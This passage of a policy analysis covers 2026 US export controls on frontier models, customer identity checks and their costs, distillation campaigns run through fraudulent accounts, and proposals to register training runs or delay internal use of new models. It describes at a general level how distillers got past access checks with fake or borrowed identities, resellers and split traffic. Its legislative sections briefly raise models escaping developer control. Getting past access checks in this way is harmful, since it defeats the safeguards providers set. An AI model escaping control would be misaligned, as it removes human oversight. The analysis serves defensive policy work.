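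Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Lutnick had confirmed the change. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. In its own tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same flaws.

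The legal basis for the directive remains doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence, and cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the rules on foreigners inside the United States cover the release of technology or source code, whereas Fable's users see only its answers, not its weights. The government could reply that rivals can copy a model by distilling its answers. The essay argues that this reply is weak because the same rules exempt compiled software, which skilled people can also reverse-engineer.

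On 18 June members of Congress asked Commerce to identify the laws it relied on (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued on 23 June. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the measure and that the law did not require them to.

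### Account, location and nationality

Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it blocked everyone, including Americans, because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

An account gives a developer an email address, a means of payment and perhaps a company name. The internet connection suggests a location, unless the user disguises it, but none of this reveals nationality. The directive barred a French engineer in Chicago but not an American on holiday in Lisbon, even though the engineer appears to be in the United States and the American in Portugal.

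Photo ID would have been of limited help, because an ordinary American driving licence, which Anthropic accepts, does not state the holder's citizenship. Even a passport can mislead, because the export rules do not treat a lawful permanent resident of the United States as foreign. Suppose one of Wexmouth's six researchers is an Indian citizen on a student visa and another is a Brazilian with permanent residence. Both hold foreign passports, but only the Indian student would have needed an export licence, so the developer would have to check immigration status as well.

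Business accounts are harder still. A company may connect a model to its internal tools, its customer service or software agents that work without supervision. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, warns that a foreign employee or contractor may use a model indirectly through any of these. Only the company knows who these users are, because the developer has verified only the American company that holds the account.

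The exemption of 26 June removed most of this difficulty. Commerce named organisations and included their foreign staff, so developers had to check which organisation held the account instead of each person's nationality. They can do that with business records. A list like this works for a model with a limited number of approved customers, such as Mythos, but would be useless for one open to the public.

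### What changed in the checks afterwards

The government did not make nationality checks a published condition of Fable's return, and there is little sign that Anthropic introduced them. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* compares two versions of the company's ID page, one from before the directive and one from nine days after it. Only the date line and the instructions for appealing a ban changed, while the accepted documents, the reasons for a check and Persona's role stayed the same. The current page still lists the same documents.

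A comparison by ConductAtlas shows that Anthropic published its new privacy policy on 8 June, four days before the letter arrived, and that the policy took effect on 8 July. These dates do not support HSF Kramer's suggestion that Anthropic changed the policy during the dispute so that it could collect data on citizenship, presumably to comply with the directive. The new clause covers images of identity documents, the information on them and facial measurements. A passport would reveal citizenship, but the clause gives only ID number and date of birth as examples of the information collected. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the clause also applies only to consumer accounts, so it would not have identified the employees of business customers.

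The larger changes came in the autumn, when Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants and OpenAI began requiring individuals with trusted access to use hardware keys. Both companies had started these programmes before the directive. The programmes establish who is responsible for an account and whether that person has a good reason to use it, which is more relevant to misuse than which country issued their passport.

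### How much of full KYC is there?

The table compares the three cybersecurity programmes. "Undisclosed" means that the company's public description of the programme includes no procedure.

| | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI: Daybreak | Google: Fairwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it unlocks | Mythos; fewer refusals on other models | Fewer refusals; specialised cyber models at the Red level | Advanced Gemini models for finding and fixing flaws |
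| Identity | Photo ID, possible selfie, company registration | Photo ID, possible selfie, company details | Undisclosed |
| Ownership | Rule on majority ownership; method of checking undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Purpose | Present, with evidence at higher levels | Present, and part of the contract for organisations | Defensive work; evidence undisclosed |
| Continuing review | Partial: monitoring, and power to withdraw access | Partial: duty to report changes, and loss of access if login security lapses | Undisclosed |
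| Records of use | 30 days for Mythos by default | Depends on the customer's existing settings | Undisclosed |
| After a refusal | New application after seven days | Another attempt only if OpenAI offers one | Undisclosed |
| Promise to keep the check | None in the programme's rules | None in the programme's terms | Undisclosed |

Developers' checks on a customer's purpose are the best developed. A bank usually accepts a customer's explanation of what an account is for, whereas Anthropic asks a testing firm for accreditations, contracts or reports. Checks on who owns the customer are the weakest, although ownership matters less for model access than in banking.

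Anthropic and OpenAI can both act on what they notice after approving a customer, but neither has published a fixed date for rechecking every customer. An organisation that changes owners after approval has to tell OpenAI if the change makes its application inaccurate. Anthropic would also apply its ownership rule to the new owner if it learned of the change.

Most of the obligations fall on customers. They must tell the truth, protect their logins and stay within the approved purpose, and they can lose access if they do not. Developers have kept the right to decide whom to check and to change the requirements. Anthropic's promises to the government on 30 June covered testing before release, sharing information about safeguards, joint research and a voluntary industry standard for security and evaluation. They did not cover customer verification, so Anthropic could relax its identity checks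 without breaking those promises.

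## Where customer checks fail and what they cost

The best-documented failures of customer checks are distillation campaigns, in which a company uses many accounts to collect a stronger model's answers and train its own model on them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of running such campaigns against Claude. By its count, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, of which MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

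In a later and larger case, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*).

### How 25,000 accounts can look ordinary

If the Alibaba-linked operators spread their requests evenly, each account made about 1,150 exchanges in 45 days, or 26 a day. A programmer can easily make that many requests in a day, so a per-account usage limit would not have exposed the operators.

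Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers bought access from proxy services that resell it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the service replaced it.

Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Even so, when a new version of Claude came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

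Other American developers were also targeted. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory accusing six companies (the four above, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting capabilities from American models since late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets.

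The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld points out that they presented no direct evidence of state direction. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies answered requests for comment. Outsiders cannot examine the account data behind the accusations, and Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it campaigns for tighter export controls. But the campaigns are very likely real, because several developers and three agencies describe much the same methods.

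How much the campaigns achieved is less clear. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. By another estimate, DeepSeek fine-tuned its R1 model on only about 6.4 billion tokens of example answers. CNAS concludes that the tokens from the exchanges would exceed that dataset "by orders of magnitude" even if divided among the three companies. An equal third would be roughly 8 to 21 times as large, but DeepSeek made only about 1% of the exchanges. If these were of average length, it collected less than 4 billion tokens from Claude in this campaign, fewer than it used for R1. Among the campaigns that Anthropic detected, at least, the exchanges appear to have been a major source of training data for MiniMax and a minor one for DeepSeek.

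Most of the fraudulent accounts probably never faced a full customer check, because Anthropic asks only a small share of users for photo ID. After the first three campaigns, it strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters had exploited most. The campaigns are therefore strong evidence that easy sign-up lets fraudsters in, but weaker evidence about what a thorough check could do.

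### Which step each kind of evasion defeats

A stricter passport check stops only some of the people who get around the rules.

| How the user gets in | What is wrong | Step defeated | What might still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | The customer does not exist | Verifying identity | Comparing documents with official records; finding links between accounts |
| Borrowed or stolen account | The customer is real, but somebody else is using the account | Tying the verified person to the login | Hardware keys; API keys that expire quickly |
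| Reseller | The account holder is real, but its users are unknown | Establishing who the user is | A fixed code for each user; approval of intermediaries |
| Genuine customer who later misuses access | Nothing, at the time of the check | Judging purpose and risk | Monitoring; power to suspend |

Suppliers in the Chinese grey market for American models sell fake identity documents, Uren reports, drawing on research by Zilan Qian. When the fakes fail, agents recruit people in low-income countries to complete the check in person. Better forgery detection would not help, because the document is genuine and the face matches it. OpenAI's rule that one person can verify only one account or organisation would at least make this recruitment expensive on a large scale. If a developer applied the rule to every account, a network of 25,000 accounts would need 25,000 willing people.

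Someone using a stolen account does not need a new identity to get past customer checks. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen logins for OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. People used the logins to make deepfake images of others without their consent. According to CNAS, the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, which illustrates how hard enforcement is. Repeating the identity checks would not have revealed the theft, because the rightful account holders could have passed them.

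Resellers cause a different problem, because information about the user often exists but does not reach the developer. A legitimate routing service such as OpenRouter may know which customer sent a request, but it has no duty to tell the developer. Cloud companies that host models see the requests, but Amazon, for example, promises customers not to share their inputs or the model's outputs with the developer. This protects honest companies' secrets but can also hide a distillation campaign from the developer.

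Some Chinese resellers, known as transfer stations, exist to hide who the user is. CNAS found that the leading reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites had completed more than 50,000 transactions. It also found that one transfer station lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary business expenses, because losing accounts is a predictable part of the business.

A distiller can also split its requests among several developers and cloud companies so that none sees the whole pattern. CNAS proposes a shared database of hashes, digital fingerprints that let companies recognise the same suspicious prompt without showing each other its text. Distillers vary their wording, so the system would also have to recognise near matches. Companies hesitate to share such signals because of US antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose about their customers'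 communications. CNAS wants the government to issue guidance on what companies may share.

### Customers who did not hide

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having ties to the Chinese military. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* explains that the sales were still legal, because American rules blocked direct access to a few frontier models but placed no general ban on Chinese-owned companies using advanced AI software. A developer that checked these customers against the lists of people and companies it may not serve would have had no reason to refuse them.

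OpenAI blocks access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can monitor them. It told the *Financial Times*, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access." After the newspaper contacted it, OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended API access for Alibaba-affiliated users the month before, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. It had detected suspected distillation and reported it to the US government.

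This is the clearest case of known customers coming under suspicion after gaining access. OpenAI knew whose accounts they were, so it could suspend them together. Anthropic, which bars Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate, had to trace 25,000 accounts held in other names. But OpenAI's policy also let a suspected distiller gain access legally. The American agencies accuse Alibaba of distilling both Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025. If they are right, neither policy kept it out. OpenAI has not said how much Alibaba's affiliates collected, so nobody outside the companies can tell which policy led to the larger loss.

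### What decades of bank checks have achieved

Banks have checked customers for much longer than AI developers have, but published estimates suggest that they intercept little illicit money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals may have laundered $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that authorities seized or froze much less than 1% of illicit flows (UN News, 2011). Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, give the UN's estimate as 0.2% and the highest estimate they found, from Europol, as 1.1%. They cite an industry survey that put the worldwide cost of financial-crime compliance at $274 billion in 2022.

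Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, concludes that compliance costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes Pol's estimate that authorities intercept about $3 billion of $3 trillion a year, and that this costs businesses over $300 billion. Pol asks whether the laws' real target is legitimate enterprise.

These ratios alone are not a good way to judge the system. Nobody knows how much criminal money exists, so the percentages rest on guesswork. Judge and Kashyap also point out that a system that deterred nearly all crime would seize very little. *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023), an essay on the money blog Moneyness, argues that the checks work mainly by forcing criminals into costly workarounds. It calls the extra expense an "AML tax" (AML stands for anti-money laundering).

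This argument suggests judging customer checks on AI by whether they have made forbidden access more expensive. In China they seem not to have. Uren reports that customers there pay as much as 70 to 90% less than the official price for Claude. Resellers keep the price down by exploiting free credits for new accounts, splitting one subscription among several people and selling records of their customers' conversations to developers who want them for distillation. Some also charge for a frontier model but supply a cheaper one. A user who needs the real model reliably may therefore end up paying more than the advertised price, but there is little sign that the checks have made ordinary use more expensive.

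Bank records also help after a crime. A US government audit surveyed staff at six law enforcement agencies, and 72% of respondents had used reports from banks and other financial businesses in existing investigations. Over three years, the US tax service's criminal investigators found a related report on the main suspect in more than 83% of the cases they recommended for prosecution. Finding a report doesn't show that it started the case, because financial businesses file so many. They filed 3.6 million suspicious activity reports in 2022, up from just over 60,000 in 1996, and Judge and Kashyap could not determine how much of the increase was defensive paperwork.

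An AI developer's records could help the police trace a hacker who used a verified account. They would be less useful after someone released a pathogen, because the check was mainly meant to prevent the release.

Suppliers of synthetic DNA have a comparable duty of care, but in a test that MIT researchers reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus.

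### A million applicants

Even an accurate check mostly refuses honest people if very few applicants are malicious. This is the base-rate problem. Suppose a million people apply to use a model and 100 of them intend serious harm. The developer's check stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 1% of the others:

Malicious applicants refused: 100 × 0.90 = 90

Malicious applicants admitted: 100 − 90 = 10

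Honest applicants refused: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

The developer has refused about 10,000 honest people and let in 10 dangerous ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the people it refused were malicious. A refusal is therefore very weak evidence that someone is malicious, and it would be unjust to report everyone refused to the police or put them on a list shared with other companies.

Now suppose the developer lets everyone use the ordinary model, which refuses dangerous requests, and checks only the 10,000 people who apply for restricted capabilities. The result depends on whether the malicious users need those capabilities. The table shows one case in which all 100 apply for them and another in which 20 find a way to do harm with the ordinary model.

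| | Check everyone | Check the high-risk tier; all 100 apply | Check the high-risk tier; 80 apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| People checked | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Malicious people refused | 90 | 90 | 72 |
| Malicious people who pass the check | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Malicious people who avoid the check | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Honest people refused | 9,999 | 99 | 99 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 0.9% | 48% | 42% |

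Limiting the check to the high-risk tier cuts wrongful refusals by 99%, and it lets no more malicious users through if the dangerous capabilities are confined to that tier. Otherwise, the number who get through rises from 10 to 28 (last column). Tiered checks are therefore reliable only if the ordinary model's safeguards are hard to bypass, since most users never face the check.

The smaller number also makes human review practical. If each review takes an hour, reviewing every refusal takes 10,089 hours when the developer checks everyone, more than a year's work for five people. In the second column it takes 189 hours. Suppose the reviewers correctly clear 90% of the honest people and mistakenly clear 10% of the malicious ones. Wrongful refusals in that column fall from 99 to about 10, but the number of malicious people admitted rises from 10 to 19 because the review gives good liars another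 chance.

All these figures hold only if each person applies once. If a malicious applicant has a 10% chance of passing and can return with a new identity each time, the chance of at least one success in seven attempts is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. Someone who wants help with a single attack needs only one success, while a distiller that wants 25,000 accounts would need about 250,000 attempts. Strict identity checks on every account should therefore hinder distillers more than lone attackers, who can keep trying unless the developer recognises them when they return.

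The same arithmetic applies to monitoring after access. In their September advisory, the American agencies suggest that developers should secretly give worse answers to accounts they suspect of distillation, so that the distillers do not notice and change their methods. SecureWorld notes that it is hard to tell a distiller from a company that uses a model heavily or a team that is testing it. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of a million honest accounts, 10,000 customers would get worse answers and, unlike customers who are refused openly, would not know to appeal. A developer could avoid much of this harm by having staff examine the evidence before it degrades any answers, and by using the method only against coordinated groups of accounts.

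### What honest users give up

An identity check creates a store of passport and face images that thieves would want. Anthropic tells users that the data is encrypted and that it discloses the data to others only when the law requires it. These protections are sensible, but confidential government records have leaked before. In 2020 reporters obtained more than 2,500 FinCEN documents, most of them reports of suspicious activity. A developer could reduce the danger by deleting the images soon after the check and keeping only the result, but staff could then no longer examine the document if the customer appealed or the police asked about it.

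Users also lose their anonymity. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and violent partners, and some would not ask if the account carried their legal name. A journalist may worry about a court order for the records. Keeping ordinary use free of identity checks avoids most of this loss. For restricted capabilities, an independent body could verify the applicant and give the developer only a code confirming that the person passed. It would reveal the name if there was strong evidence of misuse. This body would hold the sensitive records, so it would need better security than the companies it served.

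Some people cannot pass the check. Anthropic does not accept temporary paper IDs, so a person with no other suitable document has to wait for a replacement licence to arrive. In biology, the scheme of Feldman and colleagues would require independent researchers to have a sponsor, but a cautious university has little reason to risk its standing by supervising a stranger. A panel of scientists that reviewed these applicants directly would be fairer, but it would need funding.

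Judge and Kashyap describe the same conflict in banking as a trilemma between effective checks, civil liberties and access to financial services. They think the system can be improved before anyone has to sacrifice one for another. The same is probably true of AI, since a developer can accept several kinds of evidence, explain refusals and offer appeals without making its model much easier to misuse.

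The same check is harder for small firms because they have fewer staff to gather evidence and less of a track record. When fraudsters exploited Anthropic's access routes for start-ups and education, the company tightened them for everyone, including genuine start-ups and students. One remedy is to offer a limited service that requires less trust, such as Anthropic's code scans.

Foreign researchers also risk being cut off by a government, whatever they have proved about themselves. After the American directive of June 2026, a member of Singapore's parliament asked how the country would secure its access to frontier models. MDDI (2026), the digital ministry, replied that this access was helpful for specific purposes, including advanced research. A foreign laboratory that passed every check would still depend on American policy, which no developer can promise will stay stable.

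### Do open-weight models make checks pointless?

Anyone a developer refuses can download an open-weight model and run it without an identity check. If that model is just as capable, the developer's check inconveniences honest people and achieves nothing. This objection is weaker the further open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the gap had averaged four months since January. On 3 December the researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to estimate that open models were about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers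 can prepare a model for questions they have seen. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, where much of the present checking takes place.

Given these figures, there is no case for checking access to abilities that open-weight models already have. To limit the burden on honest users, a developer could review its restricted tier every few months and drop the check for any ability that people can now get from a model they can download. The remaining checks would protect only a temporary lead over open-weight models, so their value depends on whether anyone can use that lead.

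In cybersecurity, defenders can make use of a delay in attackers' access to a model. If defenders get a restricted model in January and attackers can download its equal in July, defenders have six months to find flaws, repair them and get the repairs to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks when the fixes had been published but had not yet reached users. A published fix shows an attacker where the flaw was, so a defender who repairs the code early but ships the update late may lose the advantage. The finding is evidence that open-weight models are no longer harmless, and it shows that a delay of even a few weeks can matter.

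A delay of a few months gives less protection against biological threats, because the human body can't be updated like software and it takes time to develop vaccines and stockpile protective equipment. Governments could still use the delay to improve the screening of DNA orders, for example.

Checks can also push honest users towards the very models the checks are supposed to guard against. A foreign company that has lost access once has a reason to build on a model that nobody can switch off. Fortune (2026) reported that after Anthropic's June shutdown, the Chinese developer Knowledge Atlas advertised its own models as an alternative to ones that could "suddenly become unavailable". The shutdown did not create the demand for Chinese models, which had already overtaken American ones on OpenRouter.

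Customer checks may also affect the size of the gap, which the objection treats as fixed. The American agencies accuse Moonshot of using answers from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, according to SecureWorld, and they describe distillation as central to how all six companies develop models. If the agencies are right, fraudulent accounts are one reason open-weight models are only a few months behind, and better checks would lengthen the delay. The size of this effect is unknown. CNAS explains that measuring it directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled answers, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

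## The powers, staff and secrecy that both commitments need

Registrations and customer checks improve safety only if somebody acts on the information, which takes legal authority and staff who understand it. Whoever holds the records must also protect them from theft.

### Five ways to respond to a registered run

The mildest thing an authority can do with a registration is file it, and the strongest is to forbid the run.

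| Response | Legal power | Expertise | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| File it | A duty to notify, with a penalty for silence | Clerks and a secure database | Little needed |
| Ask questions | Power to demand answers and punish false ones | Engineers who can check compute estimates and forecasts | Answers due before training starts |
| Set conditions | Power to bind one developer, with a right of appeal | Specialists in security and testing | A few weeks |
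| Impose a wait | Power to delay, with a maximum length | Staff who can use the time to test or prepare | An order before the start date |
| Forbid the run | A licensing system or a power of prohibition, with a legal test of danger | People who can defend a forecast in court | A decision before the start and a fast appeal |

Larkfield, the fictional developer, filed on 1 February for a run that would start on 1 March, which gave officials 28 days. Suppose they spent a week reading the filing and then sent questions. Under the 30-day deadline that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, Larkfield's answers would be due on 10 March, nine days into the run. Officials would need a shorter deadline, or the power to delay the run until the answers arrived.

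Setting conditions takes more judgement. Larkfield planned to strengthen the protection of its model's weights once the model scored 80% on a hacking test. A security specialist who distrusted the forecast could require the stronger protection at 60%. Larkfield would then have needed it by 18 May at the latest, because the model scored 66% that day. The specialist would have to justify the 60% figure, and Larkfield should be able to challenge it.

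At an illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour, a 30-day wait that left 50,000 chips idle would cost $72 million, or $2.4 million a day. Larkfield could recover some of this by using the chips to serve customers. But officials who can impose such a cost without giving reasons could extract almost any concession, so the law should cap the wait.

To forbid a run, the authority would have to show that a model nobody has trained yet would be dangerous. Larkfield's own forecast was 24 points too low, and an official's would probably be no better. A ban is easier to defend when it is based on facts that exist before training, such as poor security or alarming results from the developer's previous model. An order issued during the run also has to cover the saved copies of the model. By 27 May Larkfield had a copy that scored 73%, and switching off the chips would not have deleted it.

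### Powers without published rules

No American statute explicitly mentions frontier training runs, according to a post on the AI Futures Project blog. An administration that wanted to delay or forbid one would probably have to rely on the Defense Production Act or the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and nobody has used either to control the pace of a technology. The Supreme Court read the emergency powers act narrowly in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, holding by 6 to 3 that the act does not authorise peacetime tariffs and counting the lack of precedent against the government. A president who used the act to stop a training run would face the same objection.

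The European Commission can demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the market, but the AI Act gives it no explicit power to approve or postpone a training run.

American officials have nevertheless gained considerable influence over releases. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that provides for what *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) calls voluntary preclearance. The government can get access to top models up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026). But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two strongest models, and OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis treats the result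 as licensing in practice. In November The Information (2026) reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework.

Without published criteria, a developer cannot know which test result would lead officials to object, and outsiders cannot tell whether two companies with similar models got the same treatment. Calling participation "voluntary" also means little when a company that declines has to guess whether Commerce will respond by using some other power.

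Pre-registration could go the same way if officials simply received plans and called the companies that worried them. The filings can stay secret while the rules are public, as with tax returns and tax law. A developer needs to know which runs it must register, how long officials have to respond, on what grounds they can intervene, and where it can appeal.

### How Anthropic's position has changed

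Anthropic proposed registration in 2023. Since then it has made three more proposals about what the government should know and be able to stop.

| Proposal | What the government would learn | What it could stop | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 comment | Plans for runs above a threshold | Not specified | Not specified |
| June 2026 framework | Test results, risk reports, safety incidents | Deployment | An agency, or a court at the agency's request |
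| October 2026 draft bill | Evaluators' warnings of imminent risk | Release or use | A federal court |
| November 2026 essay | Risk assessments from the start of training, at least in part | Release, internal use and training | The government, through a defined process |

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June does not require developers to give notice before training. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would publish a risk report every six months and a description of each significantly more capable model at its general release. Larkfield's run lasted from 1 March to 22 June, so it could have begun and ended between two reports.

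In exchange, the government would get power over finished models. Anthropic's summary of the framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for broader authority to block dangerous deployments than existing law or the bills then before Congress provided. An agency could act if a developer skipped a required report, if the outside evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models, or in extreme cases limits on a model already in use.

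Anthropic also listed ways to restrain the agency. Lawmakers could make it go to court for every remedy, forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk, and require it to treat equally capable models alike. They could "mix and match" these options, so the framework could produce a strong regulator or a weak one.

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said it represented the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce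 Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). It would be hard to show that any model posed an "imminent" risk, and almost impossible for a model that is still being planned.

The sharpest criticism of the draft came from Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Under the draft, the court would not defer to Commerce or to the evaluators. It would have to weigh how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not have to weigh the harm of allowing it. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as safe. Hashim approves of the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment, but considers it much weaker than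 the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July.

Hashim reads the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after a capricious government had targeted it. The dates fit this reading, since Anthropic published its framework on 10 June and two days later the export-control letter made it switch off two models. After the criticism, the company said it would rewrite the draft's language on overriding state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough".

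The principles for legislation that Anthropic's chief executive sets out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) go further than any of the earlier proposals. Developers would have to complete a risk assessment each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The government could block training as well as release, under a well-defined procedure meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees, an idea that Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares to bank supervision.

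Amodei does not call any of this registration, and would let developers share sensitive information with "independent evaluators and/or regulators". But a government cannot block a training run it does not know about, so if Congress adopted the power to block training runs, it would also need to require developers to notify the government. The notice would have to arrive before the run starts, not with an assessment finished on the day it starts.

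### The 60-to-90-day wait

The wait in Amodei's essay comes after training, unlike the delay an authority might impose on a registered run. To slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve its future models for a fixed period. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

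Larkfield finished training on 22 June. With a 14-day wait, its researchers could use the new model to work on the next one from 6 July. A 60-day wait would move that date to 21 August, and a 90-day wait would move it to 20 September.

An authority enforcing this wait would have to know when training ended, which it would learn from a second filing. It would also have to decide whether the new model was "significantly" more capable and check what the developer's staff did with it. Computing records show that somebody used a model but not always for what purpose, so evaluators inside the company would need to do this checking. Saved copies are a weak point here too, because Larkfield's researchers could have started using the copy of 27 May almost four weeks before training ended, unless the rule covered unfinished versions.

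Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI needs six more generations of models after self-improvement takes off to reach the capabilities he fears. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Six waits of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone would add up to between 360 and 540 days, which is enough time for governments to act.

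The objection from the other side is that Chinese developers would catch up. Parekh reports that Amodei estimates American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. A 90-day wait equals half of a six-month lead. It would delay progress by less than 90 days, because researchers could keep working with the older model, but nobody has measured the actual delay.

### OpenAI's blueprint and the staffing problem

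OpenAI published a federal framework on 2 June 2026, eight days before Anthropic's. Khan, who works at the Institute for Security + Technology, examined it provision by provision. OpenAI proposes that Congress adopt the elements common to the state laws in California, New York and Illinois and then override the states. The framework's central requirement is that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluate each frontier model before release. Developers would also hire outside auditors every year.

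CAISI could not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. As Khan points out, the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

CAISI could have enough staff to evaluate a year's models but too few when several arrive at once. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that each evaluation occupies five specialists for six weeks. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. Evaluating them all would take 450 specialist-weeks, or ten people each working 45 weeks a year. But if six of the models arrived together and CAISI had six weeks to finish, it would need 30 specialists. With ten, it could complete only two evaluations, and the developers of the other four models could release them untested.

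Pre-registration would ease this problem, because CAISI would see the planned completion dates months ahead and could borrow staff or begin some of the work early. However, pre-registration would not itself provide the staff. Khan notes that the government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise but lacks access to the models, the latest testing methods and the developers' talent. It also lacks a workable way to share classified intelligence with the people who test models.

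Researchers have no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop one together with the companies it measures. Khan warns against Congress overriding state law before CAISI has worked out its tests. Definitions can also take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later officials had not settled which incidents companies must report.

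A registry could start sooner than a testing system because filing and asking questions need fewer new methods. Engineers can check a compute estimate with arithmetic, but nobody can yet certify that a model will stay under control. Khan similarly argues that Congress could quickly require published safety reports because templates exist.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree most about whether the government should have the power to stop a release. OpenAI would rely on evaluations, audits and legal liability for severe harm, though it leaves the standard of liability to lawmakers. Anthropic's June framework would let the government block or reverse a deployment. Registration is compatible with both approaches, but under OpenAI's, an authority alarmed by a filing could do little more than ask questions and warn others.

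### The charge of regulatory capture

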